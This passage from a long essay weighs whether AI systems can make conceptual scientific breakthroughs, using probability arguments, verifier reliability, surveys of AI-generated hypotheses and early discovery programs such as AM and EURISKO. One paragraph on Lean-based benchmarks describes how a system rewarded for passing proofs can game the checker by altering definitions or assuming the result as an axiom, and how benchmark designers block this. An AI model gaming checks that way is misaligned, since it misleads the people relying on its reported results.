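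Complete records of the work are the best evidence of who supplied an idea. The organisers of First Proof, a project that tests language models on research-level mathematics, require access and transparency from any AI company that enters the second round, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Even full records can mislead, because a person who picks the problem, suggests looking for a counterexample, or chooses the best of fifty answers has supplied some of the insight without writing any of it down. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicts that scientists who pass ideas back and forth with a model will struggle to say afterwards how much credit it deserves.

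Researchers can sometimes build this check into the design of a study. Champion describes how the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a program on arrest photographs to predict whether judges would detain a defendant before trial. To find out what the program had detected, they altered photographs so that its prediction rose or fell, then asked people to describe the difference. They deliberately asked non-experts, so that nobody would add their own theories to what the program had found. The answers were "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", which earlier research had not considered.

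To find out whether an idea went against prevailing belief, someone has to know what experts believed beforehand, preferably from a survey or a published forecast. The size of the change can then be measured. Surprisal, which Tabatabaeian and colleagues used for the mathematicians' blackboards, is high for any improbable event, even one that teaches nothing, such as a particular string of random digits. Krenn and Champion contrast it with Bayesian surprise, another measure common in computer science, which captures how far an observation changes someone's beliefs:

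Bayesian surprise = sum over hypotheses of (new probability) × log₂ (new probability / old probability)

Suppose an expert thinks a conjecture has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and then sees a computer-checked refutation. The expert's Bayesian surprise is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. For an expert who had thought the conjecture equally likely to be true or false, it is 1 bit. The same result can therefore surprise one expert much more than another. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports such a case from August 2026, when an OpenAI model settled a question in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that become unavoidable in large structures. Many mathematicians had expected the opposite answer, but Gowers had been neutral.

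Hindsight is a bad guide to whether an AI result was a conceptual breakthrough. Gowers has noticed that experts are amazed by an AI result at first, then look closely and decide that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. They may be right, but people say the same about many human discoveries after they are made.

A belief may also be widespread only because few people have tested it. Schneier points out in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that most mathematicians expected Erdős to be right about the unit distance problem, so they generally tried to prove his conjecture. An expert in algebraic number theory who tried to refute it would probably have succeeded, but no such expert had a reason to try. Schneier still considers it creative to choose the right direction and spot the connection to algebraic number theory.

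The last question, whether others have taken up the concept, comes closest to the definition of a conceptual breakthrough. RAND says to look for an idea that, once somebody explains it in words, makes people say "I get it now" and build on it. A result can be excellent without containing such an idea. For example, Krenn and colleagues used a search program to design gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than existing plans, but after half a year of study they still could not say why the designs worked.

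People tend to overlook concepts in favor of results. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says that solving a famous conjecture permanently raised his status, but he calls the version of himself who solved it "a social parasite of the much better mathematician" he was when he wrote the definitions that made the proof possible.

Whether people adopt a concept can be a misleading sign of its value. Ignaz Semmelweis found in the 1840s that hand-washing prevented deadly fevers in maternity wards, but most of his colleagues rejected the idea during his lifetime. A company's publicity can also make a weak concept popular for a year or two. The strongest evidence from adoption is people using the concept to solve problems it was not invented for, which usually takes years.

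### Whether an AI system can be a discoverer

Philosophers disagree about what "AI discovery" means. In *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* (2025), Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that discovery is an achievement that requires competence and self-reflection, which AI systems do not yet have. She holds that a discovery must express the discoverer's skill in the field, and that the discoverer must have some insight into that skill. By this standard, the palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil between fish and land animals that they had spent years looking for, made a discovery, but the farmers who struck the first pieces of China's Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 did not.

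Duede and Friedman separate the two cases by asking whether the work reveals or closes a gap in knowledge. The palaeontologists closed a gap, while the farmers succeeded only at digging a well. By this test, AI systems can count as discoverers whatever goes on inside them. But the test is less clear than it looks because it depends partly on aims: the farmers fail it because they were not trying to learn anything. A program that searches for packing rules has an aim only in the sense that its designers gave it a score to raise. Whether that is enough is close to the question Duede and Friedman hoped to avoid.

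"Can Reasoning AI Systems Make Conceptual Breakthroughs?: The Argument from Unreasonable Leaps" is more persuasive about what depends on whether machines can make discoveries. It does not propose giving Nobel Prizes to AI systems, and it concedes that today's systems usually lack the social standing of a scientist. If the critics were right that machines cannot make discoveries, science might still advance rapidly with the machines' help, and we would then have to conclude that discovery matters less to progress than people thought.

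Champion likewise cares more about progress than about who gets credit, and complains that critics confuse automating science with advancing it. She treats people and machines as a collective that makes discoveries together, and asks how much the outcome changes science. She is answering the philosophers Emanuele Ratti and Florian Boge. As she condenses their arguments, developers build existing concepts into a system, for instance through the labels on its training examples, so the system cannot produce strongly new ones. She replies that a label identifies a thing without explaining it. A program that learns from places labelled "aftershock" or "no aftershock" starts with the concept of an aftershock, but it could still lead seismologists to new ideas about how earthquakes trigger one another.

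The leap argument is about where ideas come from, so evidence for or against it has to show who or what had the idea, even though a drug works just as well whoever thought of it. Handing creative work to AI may also have a downside. Duede (2026), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, argues that some uses of AI displace the creative use of expertise instead of extending it, and that this could make science less worth pursuing.

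### Predictions that could fail

Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, complains that both sides can avoid ever being proved wrong. Now that AI solves hard mathematical problems, sceptics say that this is not what they meant by reasoning. Enthusiasts answer every gap in its abilities with "not yet", which he calls "frustratingly unfalsifiable". Leslie himself concludes that leaps like Einstein's remain uniquely human "for now", also without giving a date.

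Sceptics usually call each success a recombination of existing ideas. That label is informative only if some human discoveries fall outside it, and it could cover even general relativity, which combined the behaviour of falling bodies with a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out decades earlier. A sceptic could avoid this problem by defining recombination in advance. Judges would then sort human and machine ideas into recombinations and new concepts without knowing the source of each, and the sceptic would predict that no idea from a named kind of system will be judged a new concept before a stated date.

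An optimist would have to say how often they expect breakthroughs, because without a rate, "not yet" is compatible with any record. If they expect AI systems to produce one conceptual breakthrough a year on average, the probability of three years without any is only e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so three such years would be good evidence against their forecast. If they expect one every ten years, the probability is e⁻⁰·³, or 74 per cent, and they can fairly say "not yet".

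A few people have taken specific positions. Scientific American once stated that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math", a claim definite enough to be proved wrong. Gowers has said he will accept that AI has cleared the remaining hurdle in mathematics when a model finds a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. That proof greatly improved on the old bounds, using a method unlike anything he had considered trying. He expects AI to pass his test but sets no deadline. The test also depends on his own sense of surprise and concerns methods more than concepts.

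The most formal commitment is a bet that the AI critic Gary Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, one of which is to make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. The bet has a date, a cost limit for each task and a panel of judges. But because eight tasks are enough, Brundage could win without any such discovery by AI, so the result may be weak evidence about leaps. Marcus's separate prediction in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* is more relevant. He doubts that AI will conceive and carry out such work on its own "in the next few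 years", though he doesn't specify how many.

### The human baseline

In a comment under the bet, a reader argued that tasks of this kind demand more than general intelligence, because so few people could do them. Turing had made a similar point, comparing human minds to piles of nuclear material, in which a neutron from outside usually causes a disturbance that dies away. He thought that an idea put to most minds produces on average less than one idea in reply, and that only a small proportion of minds turn it into a whole theory.

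The absence of a machine Einstein, which sceptics often treat as evidence of a barrier, may only reflect how rare conceptual breakthroughs are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one scientist in 100,000 makes a breakthrough during a career. A group of 1,000 scientists would then have about a 1 per cent chance of including one who did, and its failure would not show that scientists cannot make breakthroughs. But this defence gets weaker as AI systems do more work. Many copies of a model can run at once, and each has read far more than any scientist. The fair comparison is by number of serious attempts, and AI systems may soon have made a lot of them.

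### How far one result should move a reader

A worked example shows why some results should change a reader's mind much more than others. Take two hypotheses. Either AI systems of the current kind face a real limit that prevents them from making conceptual breakthroughs, or they face no such limit. After each observation, the reader updates as follows:

odds of no limit, after = odds before × P(observation if no limit) / P(observation if limit)

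The reader starts at 50 per cent. The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts again from 50 per cent.

| Observation | Probability if there is a limit | Probability if there is no limit | Belief in no limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system proves a famous conjecture | 0.80 | 0.90 | 53% |
| A field widely adopts a concept that a system clearly originated | 0.01 | 0.30 | 97% |
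| The same, but a person may have supplied the idea | 0.10 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Five years pass without any such concept | 0.99 | 0.70 | 41% |

The proof barely changes this reader's view, because Zahavy and most other critics already accept that machines can prove hard theorems. But a reader who thought a limited system had only a 10 per cent chance of proving the conjecture should go from 50 to 90 per cent. The weight of a proof therefore depends on which limit the reader had in mind beforehand, and sceptics who never specified one can decide afterwards that the proof counts for nothing.

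Ten proofs would provide less than ten times as much evidence as one, because a system that can prove one famous conjecture can probably prove others, whether or not it could ever form a new concept. If the proofs were independent, ten of them would raise the first reader's confidence from 50 to about 76 per cent, so the actual increase should be smaller.

An adopted concept is much stronger evidence than five years without one, because it would be very unlikely if the limit were real. The probability of 0.01 allows for mistakes, such as an overlooked source in the training texts or an unrecorded hint. If such mistakes are ten times as likely, an adopted concept raises the reader's confidence that there is no limit to only 75 per cent. Five years without a new concept should lower that confidence only modestly, because even a system with no limit might well take longer.

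## How a reasoning model can reach an unlikely idea

Language models can produce improbable ideas even though they learn by predicting human writing. Sampling from a model routinely produces improbable text, and a reasoning system has several ways to turn a small chance of reaching an idea into a large one. Judging which improbable ideas are good is usually harder than producing them.

### Likely steps, unlikely paths

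Suppose a model has to make ten choices on the way to some idea, such as which assumption to question or which special case to try first, and makes the right choice with a probability of 0.3 each time. The probability of the whole path is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059

or about 6 in a million. None of the ten steps was a leap. At a probability of 0.3, at most two other options can have been as likely, so a reader would find every step unremarkable. Yet someone who asked for a single answer would almost certainly never see the idea.

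This calculation should include only the choices that affect the idea. Any particular long text is extremely improbable if every word choice is counted, and two proofs that differ only in phrasing contain the same idea.

Working in steps can also make a model much more likely to reach an idea than asking for it outright. A model that has to answer at once might have a one in a billion chance of giving the idea, because hardly anyone has written it next to the question. If the model first lists the assumptions behind the problem and then supposes that one of them is false, those sentences become part of its input, and the idea may now be a natural next sentence. With invented numbers, if reaching the idea takes ten steps and each has a 30 percent chance, the model is about 6,000 times as likely to reach it as when it answers at once.

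*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same multiplication as a baseline for predicting how well AI systems do on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. If a model has the same chance of avoiding a fatal mistake in each unit of work, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. The paper notes that real reasoning is more structured, and that solving a puzzle often depends more on finding one good simplification than on completing a long derivation without errors.

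Models can also backtrack. If the model in the example detects half of its wrong turns and retries those steps, its chance of success at each step rises from 0.3 to about 0.46, and the whole path becomes about 70 times as likely, at roughly 1 in 2,300. With a reliable check on every step, the model would need on average only about 33 tries in total, a little over three per step, compared with about 170,000 complete attempts with no checks.

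This helps explain why AI systems do well on proofs that people can split into smaller statements, because Lean can check each one separately. Step-by-step checking helps less when the intermediate stages look worse than the starting point, as Einstein's did on the way to general relativity.

Training with rewards changes the probability of each step. If it raised the chance at each of ten steps from 0.3 to 0.6, the whole path would become 1,024 times as likely, with a probability of about 0.6 per cent. But a very rare idea is unlikely to be rewarded directly. DeepSeek's method compares sixteen attempts at a time, so an idea with a chance of 1 in 100,000 would turn up in only about one group in 6,000. Training therefore has to use easier problems to strengthen useful habits, such as trying small cases, and those habits have to carry over to the hard problem.

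Because this training rewards success, a system can move so far from its human examples that "trained on human text" describes it poorly. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, learned only briefly from human proofs. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, it then generated over 100 million proof steps through its own exploration and did better than systems trained only on selected human data.

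### Many attempts

A developer can also run the model again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts as

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An idea with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each attempt will turn up in about 10 per cent of runs of 10,000 attempts, and in about 95 per cent of runs of 300,000. A company with enough computers can try a problem 300,000 times, which a research group of fifty people could never do.

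As a model makes more attempts at a problem, the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially. Across a set of problems, the share solved grows much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that this is because the model solves the easy problems early and the remaining ones are very hard. For example, suppose a model's chances of solving three problems in one attempt are 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 attempts at each, it should solve 55 per cent of them on average. Ten times as many attempts should raise this to 70 per cent, and a hundred times as many to 88 per cent.

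*Blind Spots* (2026) measured the gain from repeated attempts on real tasks by giving models 32 separate tries at each of a set of tasks on a computer's command line. A small model, Tmax-9B, completed about 55 per cent of the tasks on the first try and 84 per cent within 32 tries. The much stronger GLM-5.2 completed 73 per cent on the first try, fewer than Tmax-9B completed in 32. GLM-5.2 also improved with more tries and stayed ahead when both models had 32.

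When a company announces that its model solved a problem, the public therefore learns little about how hard the problem was for the model, unless the company also gives the number of attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao made this complaint in a 2026 lecture. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* as saying that "successes are announced and failures are not", and describe such announcements as a numerator without a denominator.

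### Why the check has to be nearly exact

This assumes that somebody can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Suppose a verifier passes every true idea but also wrongly passes one false idea in 1,000, which would be very good by most standards. In 300,000 attempts at the problem above, it would pass about 3 true ideas and 300 false ones. An expert who picked one of these at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of picking a true one. The table shows how this chance depends on the verifier.

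| False ideas that the verifier passes | False ideas passed in 300,000 attempts | True ideas passed | Chance that a passed idea is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 3 | 91% |
| None | 0 | 3 | 100% |

A search for rare ideas needs a verifier whose errors are even rarer than the ideas. More attempts don't help, because they add true and false ideas in the same proportion. Checking twice would cut an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million if the errors in the two checks were independent, but a model that accepts a bad argument once will often accept it again.

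A verifier that wrongly rejects true ideas does less harm if it does so at random. Rejecting half of them only doubles the number of attempts needed. But if the verifier always rejects a certain kind of idea, no number of attempts will get an idea of that kind accepted.

Google DeepMind encountered the problem of false positives in December 2025, when it ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia checks its own proofs, but in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that it returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed, so Aletheia had offered wrong answers to about a fifth of the 700 problems.

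The other 63 answers were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a version of the question that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13 problems, 8 already had published solutions. The count of new solutions was once nine but ended at five, and the team thought none of the five worth a research paper. So 13 out of 700 does not measure how often the system finds a proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against treating such records as comparable trials, because screening by a model and checking by Lean support different claims.

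A second model can reduce the experts' workload but not eliminate it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one part of a system looks for errors in a solution and another decides whether each error is real. Compared with having models vote, this cut the number of invalid solutions that reached human reviewers by 46 per cent on average, while rejecting equally few valid ones. The same cut would still leave experts about 160 of the 300 false ideas above to read.

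Lean can remove nearly all of them, which is why Adamczewski and Bloom built their test of 68 open Erdős problems on it. An AI system has to prove either the conjecture or its opposite in Lean, and an accepted proof settles the matter. Other tests of open problems accept an answer if, for instance, a proposed formula agrees with a very precise numerical value, which is good evidence but not proof. Hand-written checking programs can also fail to recognise correct solutions. In July 2026 the makers of one such test withdrew two problems because their checkers could not do this reliably.

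Even with Lean, a system that makes many attempts and is rewarded for any that pass will tend to find any flaw in the checker. A submission could change a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or assume the result as an extra axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use a program that recompiles each proof in isolation, checks that it proves the original statement, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. In September 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and four other systems scored zero.

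Developers have moved towards this kind of check. OpenAI supplied Lean certificates for all ten of the open-problem results that it released on 1 August 2026, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). *LeanMarathon* (2026) argues that proofs discovered with AI are exactly the ones that a machine-checked version should guarantee. It reports an 8,513-line Lean translation of a paper that grew out of one of Aletheia's solutions. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what they intended, and Lean does not check whether the result has already been published.

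Outside mathematics, an idea may take far longer to check than to propose. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anybody can suggest in a second but researchers would need years to test. The essay adds that people can make checking easier by doing some work beforehand, as a teacher does by writing an answer key. A physicist might do this by building a simulation, but it has to be accurate about the very thing in question.

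New concepts seem to be the hardest to reward, because Lean can't check whether a definition is interesting. But a Lean proof can introduce new definitions, and if one of them makes a hard proof possible, rewarding the proof indirectly rewards the definition. Bessis says his best work was of this kind. So rewarding proofs may produce some new concepts in mathematics, even though nobody has found a way to reward concepts directly.

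### Ideas that a model almost never produces

Making many attempts doesn't help much if the probability of a necessary step is close enough to zero. If one such step has a probability of one in a billion, then 300,000 attempts have at most a 0.03 per cent chance of including it, however easy the other steps are. Only this version of the leap argument survives, and it is a claim about the probabilities that particular models give to particular steps. Nobody can currently say what probability a model trained on the physics of 1904 would give to the steps that led to relativity.

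Raising the temperature is a crude way to reach unlikely ideas. Doubling it makes a word that was 10,000 times less likely than the most likely word only 100 times less likely, but it does the same for every other word that was equally unlikely, and most of those are nonsense.

Variety among models can help more. Suppose only one of ten models ever produces a certain idea, and it does so once in 1,000 attempts. A developer who makes all 300,000 attempts with one randomly chosen model has a 10 per cent chance of finding the idea, while one who makes 30,000 attempts with each model will almost certainly find it. This works only if the models differ.

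The best evidence on that is the survey of 6,749 scientists in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The team started from 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine with some social science and chemistry. They left out arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics, because its papers are a standard part of AI training data. For each paper, a model extracted the puzzle it addressed, the background facts, and the paper's own hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing those hypotheses.

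They then gave the puzzle and the background to 26 language models, 19 ordinary chat models and 7 reasoning models, and asked each for as many hypotheses as the paper's authors had proposed. The authors received five of these, chosen to be as distinct as possible, and rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue it. After the team removed careless responses, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

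The team measured variety with software that places texts on a map according to their meaning. The chat models' hypotheses for a given paper were close together even when the models came from different companies, so switching between companies' chat models adds less variety than it might seem to. The reasoning models' hypotheses were more spread out, and the team found no significant difference between their spread and that of the human authors' hypotheses. Model size alone did not explain the wider spread. The map is a crude measure because it doesn't separate the objects in a hypothesis from the mechanism that connects them. Still, the result counts against the idea that reasoning step by step limits a model to conventional ideas.

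Every model, reasoning or not, was weak at proposing null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect, such as that a drug does nothing for a disease it should help. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Bao and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because journals mostly publish effects that researchers found. Further training to please users seems a less likely cause, since models without that training were not consistently better.

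Some famous advances have been claims that something was absent. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found none, and Einstein later did without the ether. But the comparison with human authors is not quite fair, because they knew their preliminary results and some may have settled on "no effect" only after seeing them. A user can also ask a model for null hypotheses, so the shortage is in what models offer unprompted. The survey gave each model a single round, with no feedback or verifier, so it tested the models' first ideas more than what a long search could find.

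### No discovery without evaluation

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2001 essay, *Verification, The Key to AI*, that an AI system can build up knowledge, and keep it sound, only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue. It verified its moves by searching ahead, so nobody had to tell it which move to make in each kind of position. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it judged the positions it reached with a scoring formula that people had tuned, and it could not assess that formula. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, improved its own scoring as it played. Large databases of facts such as "birds have wings" depended even more on people, who had to find and correct every mistake.

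Sutton has since applied this to generative AI. In a talk covered in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which is nearly Campbell's list. He criticised ordinary generative models with an old joke, close to Kekulé's remark about his own draft, that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He said these models produce new things, but when nobody recognises the value of a new thing, "it flickers away and is lost".

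Sutton's argument resembles the leap argument, but he grants that pure generative models have new ideas, which Zahavy denies. He says that they cannot tell the good ideas from the bad, and he limits this criticism to models that do not evaluate their output as they run. He counts AlphaGo (famous for its move 37), AlphaProof and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as capable of "true creativity and true discovery", because they can use a game result, a proof checker or a test program to find out what worked.

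The obvious way to extend this to the rest of science is to have a language model do the evaluating, but the 2025 models in the survey did it badly. Bao and colleagues asked three AI systems to rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, on the same scale. No system's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. The scientists were harsh on weak ideas, whereas the models gave almost everything a score in the upper middle of the scale. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. A laboratory that let such a system choose the best of the system's own ideas would get inflated ratings and little useful guidance.

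A modest-sized model trained on the scientists' own preferences did better. In biology, its choice of the more novel hypothesis matched the scientist's rating 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Reviewers of conference papers agree with each other about 61 per cent of the time on similar comparisons. But a judge that is wrong about three times in ten is too unreliable to find an idea that occurs once in 100,000 attempts.

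The scientists who evaluated the ideas also had a bias, preferring ideas they thought were likely to be true. When a scientist rated an idea one point higher for probability, willingness to pursue it rose by about 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for a one-point higher novelty rating. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own work, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI's ideas, regardless of how good they thought the ideas were. These preferences are reasonable for people with limited time and money, but they systematically disfavor unlikely ideas, and more attempts cannot make up for that.

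The team adds that experts revise the standards by which they judge ideas, and that this is harder to copy than their current taste. A conceptual breakthrough often involves such a revision. Sutton's two game programs suggest that a system would need something firmer than taste to learn from. TD-Gammon could improve how it evaluated positions because every game ended in a win or a loss. Science has similar outcomes, such as predictions that come true and problems that get solved, but they arrive slowly, and by then it may be hard to tell which idea deserves the credit.

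### Breakthroughs as replacements

Another objection is that although AI systems can search widely, wide search does not lead to breakthroughs. In *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2024) dispute a theory from economics that innovation comes from combining existing ideas, so more ideas should lead to ever more innovation. They argue that breakthroughs replace old ideas instead of combining them. Combining a candle with a light bulb would not improve lighting, because the bulb does the same job better. Things that do different jobs can be combined, but the result rarely replaces either of them. A microwave oven with a television in it would be new, but it would not replace ordinary microwaves.

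They test this with the disruption index, which asks whether later papers cite a work alone or together with the sources it drew on:

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

Here A is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the sources. If 100 papers cite the work alone, 20 cite both and 80 cite only the sources, D is 0.4. The index runs from −1 to 1. A follow-up, *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (2025), gives James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA a score of 0.96 and the 2001 draft of the human genome a score of −0.005.

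Papers that drew on more widely separated fields tended to be less disruptive, in every discipline and period studied. Among disruptive papers, 48 per cent were in the same field as their most influential source, 24 times the share that random combination would produce. In a comparison of 3,382 papers with later versions of the same work, the broader versions were less disruptive. The study concludes that skill at combining ideas is a poor reason to expect an "AI Einstein".

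A longer reference list lowers a paper's score on the index whatever the paper contains, because later writers who cite the paper have more chances to cite one of its sources too. Widening a paper usually means adding references. In one pair from *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), the fullest version of the work, the count rose from 11 to 47. The effect of breadth itself may therefore be smaller than it looks, though the added references don't explain the whole pattern.

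The best example in *Innovation by Displacement* is Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Turing's paper had seven references, all standard works of mathematics and logic, and it founded the theory of computation by using a simple imaginary machine in place of systems of axioms. It didn't displace all the earlier work, since logicians still use Gödel's theorems. But Turing plainly made this advance by working on a central question of his own field, without needing ideas from distant fields.

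This tells us where to search, but it doesn't show that a machine can't search there. Li and colleagues grant that all creative thinking involves some recombination, so they object specifically to wide combinations. Other writers use the term more broadly. *The Variance Paradox* (2025), for example, defines innovation as the rearrangement of existing elements and cites Einstein's description of his own insights as "combinatorial play". The objection doesn't hold under a definition that broad.

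If Li and colleagues are right, a developer should ask a reasoning model to take the leading idea in a field, look for what it cannot explain, and propose something that does the same job better. A model can already follow that instruction, and 300,000 copies can follow it at once. But the models would have to claim that an accepted idea is wrong, and those in the survey seldom volunteered even the modest claim that one thing has no effect on another. Someone would then have to check whether any of the replacements was better, and theories about the world can seldom be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs.

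## Machine discoveries from the 1970s to 2025

Programs that propose and check ideas are much older than language models. In the early ones, programmers wrote the rules for proposing ideas by hand and published much of what they had put in. Readers can therefore compare this material with the programs' output, which is a fairly direct test of the claim that machines only repeat what people give them.

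### AM: from sets to prime numbers

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote AM, a program meant to develop mathematical concepts and guess at connections between them rather than solve a given problem. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, says he supplied 115 simple concepts, such as equality and the union of two sets, and about 250 heuristics. He supplied nothing about numbers or proof.

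Each concept was a form with about 25 blanks, for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, and Lenat left most of them empty. The program kept a list of blanks to fill, with reasons for filling each one, and always chose the blank with the best reasons. It created new concepts as it worked.

One heuristic was to weaken any test that almost everything fails. Hardly any two sets that AM compared were equal, so it weakened equality, and one result was a test of whether two collections have the same length, which is the beginning of the concept of number. AM went on to arithmetic, where a second heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation. Inverting multiplication means finding a number's divisors. A third heuristic was to look at extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes. AM also conjectured that every number breaks down into primes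 in only one way, though it could not prove anything.

The heuristic about extreme cases also led AM to numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12, which has six, more than any smaller number. Lenat had not come across this concept, and he developed a small theory of such numbers. He then learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915 and found the same regularity in their prime factors. This is the best evidence that AM did more than repeat what Lenat had put into it, since he could hardly have built in a path to a concept he didn't know.

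Most of the output was less impressive. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat counted about 200 new concepts, of which about 130 were worth exploring and two dozen were significant. The rest were "real losers". One checked whether two things were equal and then put the word "True" or "False" into a set. He also called the heuristics "compiled hindsight", because they came from mathematicians who already knew which habits work. Defenders of the leap objected to Simon that anyone can devise a procedure for a discovery already made, and because of this hindsight, the same objection can be made to AM's route to the primes.

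Lenat later found a second hidden source of AM's success. AM's concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, and it created new ones by making small changes to their code. Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical concept often produces the code for another. For example, a Lisp program checks whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest of each list. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a program that checks whether the lists have the same length. In most other programming languages, a random deletion would probably leave nonsense.

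This raised the question of "where the meaning really resides", as Lenat and Brown put it in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They conceded that any system generating enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could read as mathematical concepts. So part of the credit for AM's discovery of number belongs to Lisp and part to Lenat, who recognised the result as number. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat admitted that some of the rules he listed separately were merged into large blocks of code in the program, which makes it hard to say exactly what he had built into it.

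### EURISKO and the war game

AM's progress stopped a few steps beyond sets because it had no good way to get new heuristics for the subjects it reached. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts that it could modify like any others. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that this hardly worked at first, because small changes to the Lisp code of a good heuristic almost always produced a useless one. He solved this by designing a language that divides each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, so that changing one slot usually gives a rule that still makes sense. Lenat had to engineer this match between language and subject, which AM had got by luck.

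EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat described the game to the program in 146 new concepts and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships with one huge weapon each. Each ship had about 50 settings with about ten values each, so the program could not try every design. Instead, it changed the fleet, at first randomly, simulated battles between the versions, and derived new design rules from the differences between winners and losers.

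The program's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Most opponents brought about 20 big ships. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the program with 81 ships and its opponent with 15, and four more exchanges destroyed the rest of the enemy fleet. The program's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then removed the loopholes it had used, and a different EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

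A typical EURISKO discovery exploited the rule that a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. The program designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The designers of the game had analysed it by computer and concluded that about 20 giant ships were best. EURISKO's answer contradicted informed opinion and was right. Lenat thought that the program's lack of common sense helped, because human players assumed that what works in real life would work in the game. But he also reviewed the runs about every twelve hours of machine time, deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40.

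EURISKO did much less for mathematics, which people had explored for centuries. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, but it produced no powerful new heuristics for sets or numbers. Lenat had also hoped that it would improve its own control code, but its attempts always introduced bugs. EURISKO is good evidence that a program can find what its maker did not expect in a small artificial world that people have barely searched, but it gives little reason to think that the same program could have changed the concepts of a mature science.

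### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a series of programs named BACON, after Francis Bacon, to find laws in tables of measurements. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) gives their main heuristics. If a quantity stays constant, the program reports a law. If two quantities rise together, their ratio may be constant, so the program calculates it. If one falls as the other rises, it tries their product. It then treats the ratio or product as a new quantity and starts again.

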